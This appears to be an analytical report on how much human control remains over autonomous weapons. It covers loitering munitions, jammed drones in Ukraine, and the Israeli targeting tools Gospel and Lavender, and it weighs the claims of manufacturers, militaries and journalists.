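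DODAAM then gave the gun three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun fires unless the supervising operator overrides it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. The company said all its customers had chosen the first mode. Those customers reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

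This account comes from DODAAM, which is also the only source on how its customers set their guns. The claim about safeguards is still fairly believable, because a company gains little by admitting that buyers did not trust its product. The claim about current settings is weaker, because at best it was true when DODAAM made it, and customers could have changed the mode afterward.

The password is a real obstacle to a careless soldier or an intruder at the console. It does much less to restrain the buyer's own commanders, who presumably decide which mode the gun runs in and who knows the password. Human approval on this gun is therefore mostly the buyer's declared limit, because the maker supplies the password feature but the buyer decides whether to use it.

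The buyers wanted human approval because they feared errors, and that fear could lessen as the technology improves. DODAAM was reportedly working on software that would tell friend from foe by uniform. If the software worked well, a customer might see less need for the operator, although recognising a uniform would not show whether someone was wounded or trying to surrender.

Boulanin and Verbruggen report two views on whether anyone could lawfully use the unsupervised mode. The first is that nobody could, because the gun cannot tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. The second is that it depends on the place, and that a commander could use the mode in an area like the DMZ if there was good reason to think that no civilians were there and the circumstances made the use of force proportionate. Under the second view, the fence and the warning signs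 are part of the safeguard. This view is plausible for a sealed frontier, but less so for an air base, where cleaners, contractors and delivery drivers may come and go.

### Brimstone: a laser for choosing the target

Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search for a target, whereas most guided missiles home in on one that a person has already picked. Before launch, an operator sets the area in which the missile may attack and has to judge whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside it. The missile then scans the area with radar for armoured vehicles. It can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings because their radar images do not match its target profile. Missiles fired together can divide up the targets so they do not all hit the same tank.

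Boulanin and Verbruggen found no mode in which a searching Brimstone waits for approval after launch. Alternatively, someone can guide the missile by pointing an external laser at a chosen vehicle. If a family is sheltering behind a tank, that person may see them and hold off, whereas the radar search only identifies the target as a tank.

The laser is an additional way of guiding the missile, which can still search for targets by radar. Laser guidance requires someone to have the target in view, which may mean flying or standing closer to the enemy, and to deal with targets one at a time. A crew facing a column of tanks would have good military reasons to prefer the radar search. Whether a person chooses each target therefore depends on the crew's orders and the tactical situation, and the phrase "Brimstone strike" is used whether or not a person did.

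Operators of the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile and its air-launched relative, the Joint Strike Missile, make more of their decisions during preparation. They turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, which they store in a target library. The missile compares what its infrared seeker detects with these models to determine a ship's class. Operators also set where the missile may fly and attack, and can reprogram these criteria to suit different rules of engagement. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, estimates that the probability of hitting a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero, presumably assuming that operators have filled the library correctly.

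### Harpy and Harop: radars and everything else

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy, often described as the first loitering munition, in the 1980s for the narrow purpose of destroying the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Its users set a search area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies to the area, circles, and dives at the source of any matching signal it detects. IAI advertises it as fully autonomous. It has a range of 200 km and can stay in the air for nine hours.

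The Harpy carries no camera. If the radar it is diving at goes silent, it breaks off the dive and resumes circling. With the original version, the enemy can therefore stop an attack by switching off the radar, but the side that launched the Harpy apparently cannot stop it. The attacker benefits whether the radar is destroyed or switched off, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles.

The Harop, IAI's later model, has daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. According to the company's description, quoted by Watts and Bode (2023) in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the munition flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it towards the target, uses the video to select what to hit, and orders the attack. The operator can also abort. This human approval suits a weapon that users send against vehicles, guns and buildings as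 well as radars.

Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. Watts and Bode quote analysts who describe it as homing in on radars unaided, but Watts and Bode list only cameras among its sensors. A munition needs a radar receiver to home in on radar signals, so either the list is incomplete, or the analysts are mistaken or have another version in mind.

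The approval mode is also ambiguous. Boulanin and Verbruggen label it "human-in-the-loop" but describe an operator who supervises the munition and can abort until a few seconds before impact, which by itself is a veto. IAI says the operator picks the target first and can also abort, which would be stronger control than either approval or a veto alone.

Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. It hit six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus, and an operator reportedly approved the strikes. Armenia's defence ministry said the bus was carrying military volunteers and that seven of them died.

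IAI's Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, carries a radar receiver and cameras. It can reportedly hunt radars on its own, but an operator guides it when it relies on the cameras. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) notes that IAI promises the operator control up to the last moment but also offers "fully autonomous" operation as an option. Kayser thinks the option most likely means attacking without human approval, though the company's wording is unclear.

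Dividing the work by sensor makes some sense. Few things besides an air-defence radar transmit like one, so the target profile is narrow, whereas a truck on a video feed could belong to anyone. But a radar receiver gives no information about the people near the radar it detects. A Harpy would dive at a radar beside a clinic just as it would at one in an empty field, unless its users had excluded the area beforehand.

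Germany, Britain and the United States each began developing loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, but none of these projects got beyond development. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen consider the controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason. This left most of the market for radar-hunting munitions to Israel, which exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries.

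### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a 7 kg quadcopter that can fly for 30 minutes and carries a small warhead for use against people, light vehicles or equipment. In 2021 it became the most famous example of a weapon that may have attacked people without a human decision. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how accounts of the weapon changed.

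In 2018 STM called the Kargu an autonomous attack drone with "both autonomous and manual modes". Its promotional video advertised that an operator could enter a target's coordinates and leave the drone to strike them. It also showed software that appeared to identify a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then hit. Other publicity mentioned deep learning, in which software learns to recognise objects from many examples.

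In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which reports to the Security Council, devoted one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages to drones used in fighting a year earlier. Forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord had driven back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar, and the Panel wrote that drones had hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys. It agreed with STM's publicity that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, calling it a lethal autonomous weapon system and saying that such systems were programmed so that they could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

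News coverage presented the episode as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied in June 2021 that the drone had carried out autonomous strikes in Libya. A month later the company stated that human operators fully controlled every mission and that the drone used autonomy only for navigation. STM's newer brochures drop the word "autonomous" from the drone's title and describe an operator who performs the strike, though they still mention an automatic target recognition system.

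Bode and Watts think STM changed its description of the drone but probably not the drone itself. The timing supports this view, as does the surviving reference to target recognition, which goes beyond navigation. But that reference is also consistent with the new description, because recognition software can help an operator who makes the decision. The older advertising is not a reliable guide to the drone's abilities, since a company selling a new weapon has an incentive to exaggerate.

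The Panel's sentence about data connectivity fits at least three kinds of attack:

- An operator types in coordinates, and the drone flies there and explodes. STM had advertised this in 2018.
- An operator picks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after the link drops.
- The drone searches an area and attacks whatever matches its target profile.

The machine selects the target only in the last case. The Panel seems to have meant that case, because it wrote of a capability to "fire, forget and find". But the first two would also let the drone attack without a link, and either could be consistent with STM's denial, since a person would have chosen the target.

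The Panel did not explicitly state that any Kargu-2 was running in an autonomous mode when it attacked. It referred to heavy casualties in the battle but did not attribute any particular death to the drone. It also wrote that the convoys were attacked by remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous systems such as the Kargu-2, so it is unclear which weapon carried out which attack. Records of how the operators set the drones, or testimony from the operators, could settle these questions. The episode is good evidence that STM advertised a capability and then stopped advertising it, but without such records or testimony it is poor evidence that a machine chose whom to attack in Libya.

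### What 24 loitering munitions have in common

Bode and Watts wanted to know how widely such capabilities had spread and whether human control had suffered. Their catalogue, completed in April 2023, covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. They deliberately included established producers, newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included some weapons that never entered service. The catalogue is therefore a useful survey of designs, but the share of its entries with a given feature does not show how common that feature is among loitering munitions worldwide.

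For each weapon, they recorded what it could do by itself in flight and in an attack, and what the operator did. They turned first to makers' brochures and defence ministries' statements, then to the press, other researchers' databases and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material.

All 24 munitions appear able to navigate by themselves to some extent. Makers advertise most of them as needing human approval, and descriptions of a majority mention a way to call off an attack, for example if a civilian appears. At least eight, including the Kargu-2, two versions of the American Switchblade, and the Australian Drone40, seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control over each strike is a widely accepted principle, but that the munitions appear to have a latent capability to select and attack targets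 without it.

The first conclusion is well supported as a finding about what companies say, but the second is too broad for the whole group. Recognition software appeared in a third of the sample, and much of what makers call autonomy concerns the final approach to a target that a person has chosen. Poland's Warmate, for example, has a "fully autonomous attack mode" that is used against a selected target. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous but says it strikes targets the operator designates.

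Makers can also describe the same product in different ways. UVision, another Israeli company, has advertised its Hero-30 as able to operate autonomously, semi-autonomously or manually, and a 2022 brochure states that an attack always requires manual control. Kayser observes that some companies use "autonomy" to suggest innovation while others stress human decisions, perhaps with the political debate in mind. The two researchers acknowledge this weakness in their sources. They never saw the weapons tested or used and do not know the rules under which armies operate them, so they do not claim that any army has used the automatic features they list.

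The evidence on targets is more solid. Only three of the 24 munitions are mainly for attacking radars, while eight are mainly for armoured vehicles and 13 for soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal to kill people, and companies market several specifically for fighting in cities. The case for letting a munition attack by itself is strongest when the target is an isolated military radar, but few munitions in the sample are mainly for that purpose. With the rest, much more depends on the person who approves the strike.

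Bode and Watts extend their argument about air defences to these munitions, whose longer range and flight time make it harder to foresee where and when they will strike. Their argument may be right, but their material can show it only indirectly, because brochures describe what operators can do and almost never how long they look at the screen or how often they reject a target.

### What a maker's promise of approval proves

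STM states that operators control every Kargu-2 mission, which is a claim about how soldiers use the weapon as well as how STM designed it. A manufacturer knows its design and what it taught its customers, but it seldom knows how a customer set the weapon on a particular day of fighting, so STM's statement is not strong evidence of what soldiers did.

STM's incentives weaken the statement further. The company was facing worldwide publicity about killer robots and had strong reasons to deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so its denial should change a neutral reader's mind very little.

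How much weight to give a company's assurance of human control depends on what would make it false. Samsung's spokesman said that the SGR-A1 could not fire automatically. An engineer with access to the gun could check that claim, which, if true, would hold for any owner. DODAAM said that its customers had chosen human approval, which described their settings only at that time. The chief executive of DefendTex, which makes the Drone40, has said that the drone will never attack a target without human confirmation. That promise covers future versions too, but it depends on the company's intentions. The drone can reportedly already distinguish the radar profile of a T-72 tank.

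When a weapon already has recognition, tracking and steering, the software step that waits for a person's approval may be all that prevents it from attacking automatically. Removing that step could be a small change, but making the result usable is harder. An operator can reject a false detection in a few seconds, whereas without one the same error wastes a munition and may kill bystanders. Software that is accurate enough to suggest targets may be far too inaccurate to choose them, so the ability to attack unaided can be installed and still have little military use.

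Users who could switch off human approval have had their own reasons to keep it on, and those reasons are better evidence that it will stay on than a maker's promise. The Super aEgis II's customers feared mistakes. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in control of the Harop when attacking an enemy's army. Users of Israeli munitions seem to have reserved the automatic mode for radars, which are the easiest targets to recognize.

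The interests that favour human approval can change. The Russian agency behind the Marker, an experimental armed ground robot, has described an operator who approves each engagement, but it also expects combat robots to develop towards "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator", as Kayser reports. Jamming gives armies a more immediate reason to reduce that role, because an operator who has lost the radio link cannot approve anything. Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the company that makes the Switchblade, has promoted greater autonomy as a way to make its munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. If an army's drones keep losing their links, as Russia's Lancets and many others can in the war in Ukraine, a setting that requires human approval prevents some of its attacks.

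## Drones that attack after losing their operator

Both armies in the Russia-Ukraine war use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. Both sides jam radio so heavily along the front that many drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official said the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50% and hoped that onboard guidance could raise it to 80%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

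Jamming tends to be worst near the end of the flight, because armies put jammers close to what they want to protect and radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it. The jammer is 20 times closer, so in open air its signal reaches the drone 400 times stronger than the pilot's. According to the defence publisher Janes, Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, told a forum that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. The drone then attacks the target by itself.

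A commander who wants a person to approve each attack therefore has to get that approval before the drone nears its target, or use a control link that jamming can't cut.

### Following, finding again and searching

News reports call drones "autonomous" for doing any of three jobs, which leave very different decisions to a person.

In the simplest method, the pilot puts a box around a target such as a tank on the screen, and software keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it. The pilot decides what to attack and whether to attack it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex said that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank, at a range of 20 km, without the extra guidance. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes what may be the same strike, in which a human selected the tank and the drone flew the last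 part alone after its link failed.

Smoke, trees or interference can hide the target, and the software then has to find it again, which engineers call reacquisition. The operator chose the original target, but without a link nobody can confirm that the drone has found the same vehicle. If two similar trucks drive into a wood and one comes out, the drone may attack it even if the operator chose the other.

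In the third job, searching, people choose only the area, the target profile and the launch time, and the software picks the individual target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before letting them search. He thinks a drone sent 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

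The same airframe, camera and computer can be used to follow a target, find it again after losing it, or search for a new one. The 2012 US design rule bars a semi-autonomous weapon from selecting new targets once it is cut off from its operator, so it would allow following and forbid searching. Finding a lost target again would comply only if the drone identified the original target correctly.

### Forty seconds without a veto

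Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 1,000 metres from a vehicle the pilot has marked. The drone needs 40 seconds to reach the vehicle, and nobody can call it off during that time. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 60 metres in the same time, which is enough to come out of a house and reach the vehicle.

If the link holds until the drone is 500 metres from its target, 20 seconds pass between the pilot's last look and the strike. Waiting until then to mark the target reduces the chance that the scene changes after that look, but raises the chance that a jammer cuts the link before the pilot has marked anything.

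Being unable to call off an attack for forty seconds is not unusual in war, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and the pilot has at least seen the target. A drone that searches for ten minutes without a link can't be called off for 15 times as long, and when contact ends its operator doesn't yet know what it will attack.

### How good the evidence is for each drone

Claims about these drones come from the manufacturers selling them, armed forces describing their own or the enemy's weapons, and people who have taken captured drones apart. The table covers systems that reports often mention.

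| System | What it reportedly does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | Finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Maker's claim |
| TFL-1 module (Ukraine) | Takes control for the last 500 metres | Maker's claim |
| Bumblebee (used by Ukraine) | Distinguishes a target, locks on and attacks, with or without a pilot | Military statement |
| Mid-range strike drones (Ukraine) | Identify and engage targets, and reject decoys | Military statement |
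| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Follows a marked target | Combat footage |
| V2U (Russia) | Selects and attacks targets after launch | Wreckage examined by Ukraine |
| Shahed MS001 (Russia) | Recognises objects | Ukrainian military statement |

The Saker Scout became known in 2023, when reports described Ukrainian drones that could find and attack targets without direct human intervention. According to TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, those reports mostly concerned tanks and other vehicles, and no deaths had been confirmed at the time. The reports are weak evidence that soldiers routinely let the drone choose its targets.

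A video published in January 2024 showed a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The lock-on mode had reportedly had problems for months. This is evidence that the Lancet followed a target badly, but not that it searched for one.

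The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a drone guidance module called the TFL-1. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units already use the company's drone with this guidance. The company says that the module's price starts at $150 and that it makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the technology can be used to navigate, to fly towards a target or to choose one, so the company sees target selection as another use for much the same equipment.

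It can be hard to tell which of the three jobs a military statement describes. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Khartiia brigade says the Bumblebee, a drone made by the American businessman Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, works with or without a pilot, including under jamming, but "without a pilot" could mean only the final approach. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the ministry goes further, saying its mid-range drones use a neural network to identify and engage targets and to tell real equipment from decoys, in attacks that can reach more than 50 km behind the front. Rejecting a decoy is part of choosing a target, unless a person marked the vehicle first and the software only checks it.

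Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone in June 2025 and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*). McAuliffe reports that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. Ukraine is not a neutral examiner, but a drone without that hardware has no way to receive approval during its flight.

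It is unclear how often drones attack after losing their operator. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, but it does not give the starting number. In most of those strikes, a person seems to have marked the target. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by TSN, thinks that very few, if any, of the millions of drones used in the war have been fully autonomous.

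### The "Terminator" test

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that about two years earlier an army unit had sent ten quadcopters to kill whatever they found in a zone near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

According to TSN, the drones flew 3 to 5 km to the front in about ten minutes and then entered "Terminator mode", in which software found and attacked targets. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drone saw would be killed. People had chosen the area and time of the attack, but by his account the target profile excluded almost nothing.

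Afterwards the unit flew piloted drones over the zone to check the results. According to TSN, they found several dead soldiers and a truck, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two soldiers. Nobody has produced a video of the attacks. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not present, and he has not named the unit. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test, and an officer in one of the army's drone regiments said he had never heard of it. The date is also imprecise. TSN places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

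The conclusion that the ten drones killed these soldiers rests mainly on where the bodies lay, but ordinary drones and artillery were also killing people there. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) adds that the scene closely resembled other deaths caused by Ukrainian drones. This is consistent with Kokhanovskyy's account, but also with piloted drones having killed the men earlier. A survey of the zone just before the launch would have helped rule that out, but the published accounts don't mention one. McAuliffe also questions whether the drones selected their targets, since they were reportedly pre-programmed.

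Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest too. He now runs Aero Center, which develops autonomous interceptor drones, and he wants the government to let these drones finish an attack automatically. But if he had invented the story as an advertisement, he would probably have claimed more than one small test that nobody followed up. Tom's Hardware's summary of what former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times also mentions that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, but the wording leaves unclear whether Fedorov confirmed this himself.

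A test of some kind probably took place, but it is much less certain that the software selected and killed those particular soldiers. The unit itself may not know. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026. About six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One, a small fixed-wing Molniya, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

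The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the newspaper that Russian operators had directed the drone at the station and that its software had then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) goes through their evidence point by point.

The drones had cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and the Ukrainians detected no radio signals from any of them. If this is correct, nobody could approve or stop the attack after launch. A 14 km flight takes more than nine minutes at the 25 metres per second used in the earlier example. But the missing antenna doesn't show who chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without a link could follow a preprogrammed route.

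Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers in Russian drones of this type, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the hardware. Versions of this computer are sold to students and start-ups from $249. It is powerful enough to recognise targets, but a drone can also use it to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, which these drones carried. The computer's presence is therefore only weak evidence that the drones used it to recognise targets.

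The software modules were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code. They say it showed which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying a fixed route to a fixed point would not need that information. This is the strongest reason to believe that this type of drone could select targets, though it depends on one side's reading of the code.

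The link to the fatal drone is weaker. Meduza observes that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and accounts differ on whether those drones came from the same attack or from earlier ones. But Tom's Hardware reports that investigators also recovered modules from the 6 July attack. Since the fatal drone hit a wall on the way, its target can't be determined from the point of impact.

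Rzeczpospolita reported that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, if the findings were confirmed. Other outlets left out that condition, which seems worth keeping.

Even if every finding is right, people chose the petrol station. McAuliffe calls this "partial autonomy", while Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous. The ICRC's definition would probably cover the drone, because no person picked the particular object or the moment of the strike. A government could still say that its operators select all targets, if it counts the station as the target.

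The machine's choice of a propane tank also did not directly cause the deaths, which happened when the drone failed to clear a building. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the wall or noticed the people beside it, but might also have flown on and hit the tanks, with worse results. Requiring a human to mark the tank would not have changed the earlier decision to send explosives at a petrol station in a city. The city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software.

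### What Ukraine and Russia say

Ukraine's declared limit is that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", according to its Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The tests required a drone to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Hindustan Times reports the assurance as a promise that a human decides to use the technology. The difference matters because someone who switches on a search mode has decided to use the technology without deciding whom to strike.

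Ukrainian officials and company representatives also describe a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack. According to *Potrjeno*, they said human control lowers the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians. Read literally, the ban would outlaw the TFL-1, which works only in the final stage. The ban makes more sense if it stops software from deciding to attack but still lets it steer the drone.

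Kokhanovskyy's planned air-defence system, ALITA, is to have 16 launch platforms and 64 interceptors to counter Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. He told reporters that every step can be manual or automatic, but the rules require a person to confirm the target at the end. Two operators would be enough for all 64 interceptors. Kokhanovskyy says that officials are already discussing with industry whether to relax this requirement.

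Other statements fit the declared limit less well. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor, as designed to destroy incoming drones without a human approving each interception. But Outlook India reports that the defence ministry said in June 2026 that, with its new interceptors, an operator selects the target and gives the order. These may be different products, or Octopus may be able to do more than the rules allow.

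Fedorov told the New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. This is harder to reconcile with Ukraine's official position, as Mako describes it, that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The tests were attacks on real targets, even if a ministry might not count testing as fielding. People could have been near the targets, although Meduza notes no reports of deaths. The "Terminator" test may not have broken any rule, since the published accounts don't show whether the ban was in force at the time.

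Russia has said much less. According to Outlook India, it has not publicly confirmed that the Zaporizhzhia drone selected its own target. In talks at the United Nations, it has resisted new binding rules. The agency behind its Marker robot said that an operator approves each engagement, but Marker is one experimental ground vehicle, and the statement does not show how soldiers set V2U or Molniya drones.

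### Should the operator go?

Operating drones near the front has become extremely dangerous. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, and that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week. Wounded soldiers can wait one to three days for evacuation. Many frontline units have only 50–60% of the people they should have. Fedorov, then a minister, said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

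His immediate plan was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual aim. Flying from a distance protects operators as well as autonomy does, and it leaves the choice of target with a person. Losses among operators are therefore a reason to move them farther away, and to replace them only if no link can reach that far. The shortage of soldiers is a somewhat better argument for autonomy, since one person can launch many drones that need no pilot. Jamming is the strongest argument, because it can cut off a remote pilot's control wherever he sits. A drone that transmits nothing also doesn't reveal its operator's location.

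A jammed radio link doesn't always force an army to give up human approval. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia and Ukraine both turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025, when they were struggling to get machine learning to work at the front. These drones trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so a jammer can't cut the connection. The pilot can approve or abort an attack until the end if the target is within the cable's reach. Russia also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Neither method will suit every long-range attack.

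King argues that keeping a person involved is, for now, more effective militarily as well as morally right. His argument could weaken as the software improves, but Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor who studies the ethics of technology, wants a ban however accurate the machines become. She believes killing by AI strips soldiers of dignity and blurs the attacker's responsibility. Azhnyuk replies to such worries that any tool can be used for good or bad and that a human decides how to use it. That is a fair answer for a pilot who marks a tank, but it is less convincing for a drone sent to kill everything in a zone, because the person who launches it can't know whom it will kill.

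Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists the commander, operator, developer, engineers and certifying authority as people who might each be to blame for a wrong strike by a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Responsibility may be clearer than critics suggest, because the law still binds the commander who orders an attack, whatever software the drone runs. Proving what that commander ordered is harder, particularly if the drone sent no video and destroyed its computer when it exploded.

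Automatic target selection is easiest to justify in interceptors, since a Shahed drone carries nobody and may be heading for an apartment block. A rule relaxed for that purpose would need careful wording, because ALITA's developers say it will also be able to shoot down helicopters, which carry people.

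## Targeting software with human sign-off

A drone that searches for its own target chooses it minutes or seconds before it strikes. Armies also use software much earlier, to help decide which buildings and people go on a target list. This software suggests targets but does not fire weapons, and the armies that use it say a person approves every strike, often well in advance. With that much time, human approval ought to be more reliable than it was on the Vincennes. The dispute is over how much of that time people spend on each target.

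### From surveillance data to a ranked list

A decision-support system for targeting starts with records such as intercepted calls, satellite images, phone locations and informants' reports. The software works out which records concern the same person or place, for example by linking a phone number to a name and the name to a house. It can then compare people or places with examples that analysts have labelled. Someone whose contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters gets a high score and goes near the top of the list of possible targets.

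People choose the score above which someone counts as a potential target. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people score above 80 and nine in ten of them are fighters. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, who resemble fighters less closely, so perhaps only six in ten of them are. Without any change to the software, the list has doubled and the number of people on it by mistake has risen from 1,000 to 5,000.

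Several people may then sign off. An analyst accepts that a building is a military headquarters, a planner estimates how many civilians a bomb would kill, and a commander orders the strike. The planner and commander rely heavily on the analyst's decision. A commander who reads "headquarters" in the file will weigh the strike as an attack on a headquarters, even if the building is now a clinic.

### Why such software usually isn't an autonomous weapon

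Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates only during the attack. Decision-support software can help in every phase, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting goals is still mostly aspirational.

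They also say that an autonomous weapon executes a decision, whereas decision-support software facilitates one, because a user interprets its output and decides about the particular target. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

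The safeguards therefore differ. A weapon needs bounds set in advance or a way to stop it. For decision-support software, Blanchard and Bruun think it matters most whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. An officer who sees a name and a score, but not the evidence behind them, can do little of this.

The two researchers admit that the categories blur, citing Patriot, whose classification depends on which mode the crew has set. The same reasoning applies to a target list. If officers must accept every name on it, the software is choosing the targets in practice, even though it still counts as decision support on paper. The argument for not calling it an autonomous weapon is that a person makes the decision, and that argument weakens as the person does less.

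*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) also distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. Israel's army and its critics disagree about which of these the army's best-known tools do.

### Gospel and Lavender: the army's account

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other fixed objects, while Lavender deals with people. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by Israel's +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army was using AI to generate more potential targets in Gaza than ever before. IEMed (2025) describes an older tool, Fire Factory, which Israel used in 2021 to plan air strikes quickly.

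The Israel Defense Forces denies that any of its tools selects targets. According to the IDF (2024), Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that an analyst might look into. Three people or groups of people then have to act:

- An analyst examines the basis for the suggestion independently and decides whether the object is a lawful target.
- An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
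- An operational commander decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military gain and the civilian harm expected from that particular strike.

The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

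As declared, this limit is strong because it requires separate decisions by people with different jobs. But it is mainly a description of rules. Neither statement gives the time analysts spend on a suggestion or the number they reject, which would show whether the checks work as intended.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) presented the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Their account differs from the army's on nearly every point about junior militants.

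| Question | The IDF's account | The officers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant |
| Who checks a name? | An analyst, then an authorised officer | Often one officer, for about 20 seconds |
| What does the check establish? | That the person is a lawful target | That the person is male |
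| How does the army limit civilian deaths? | By assessing each strike individually | By a fixed number for each junior militant, at times 15 or 20 |

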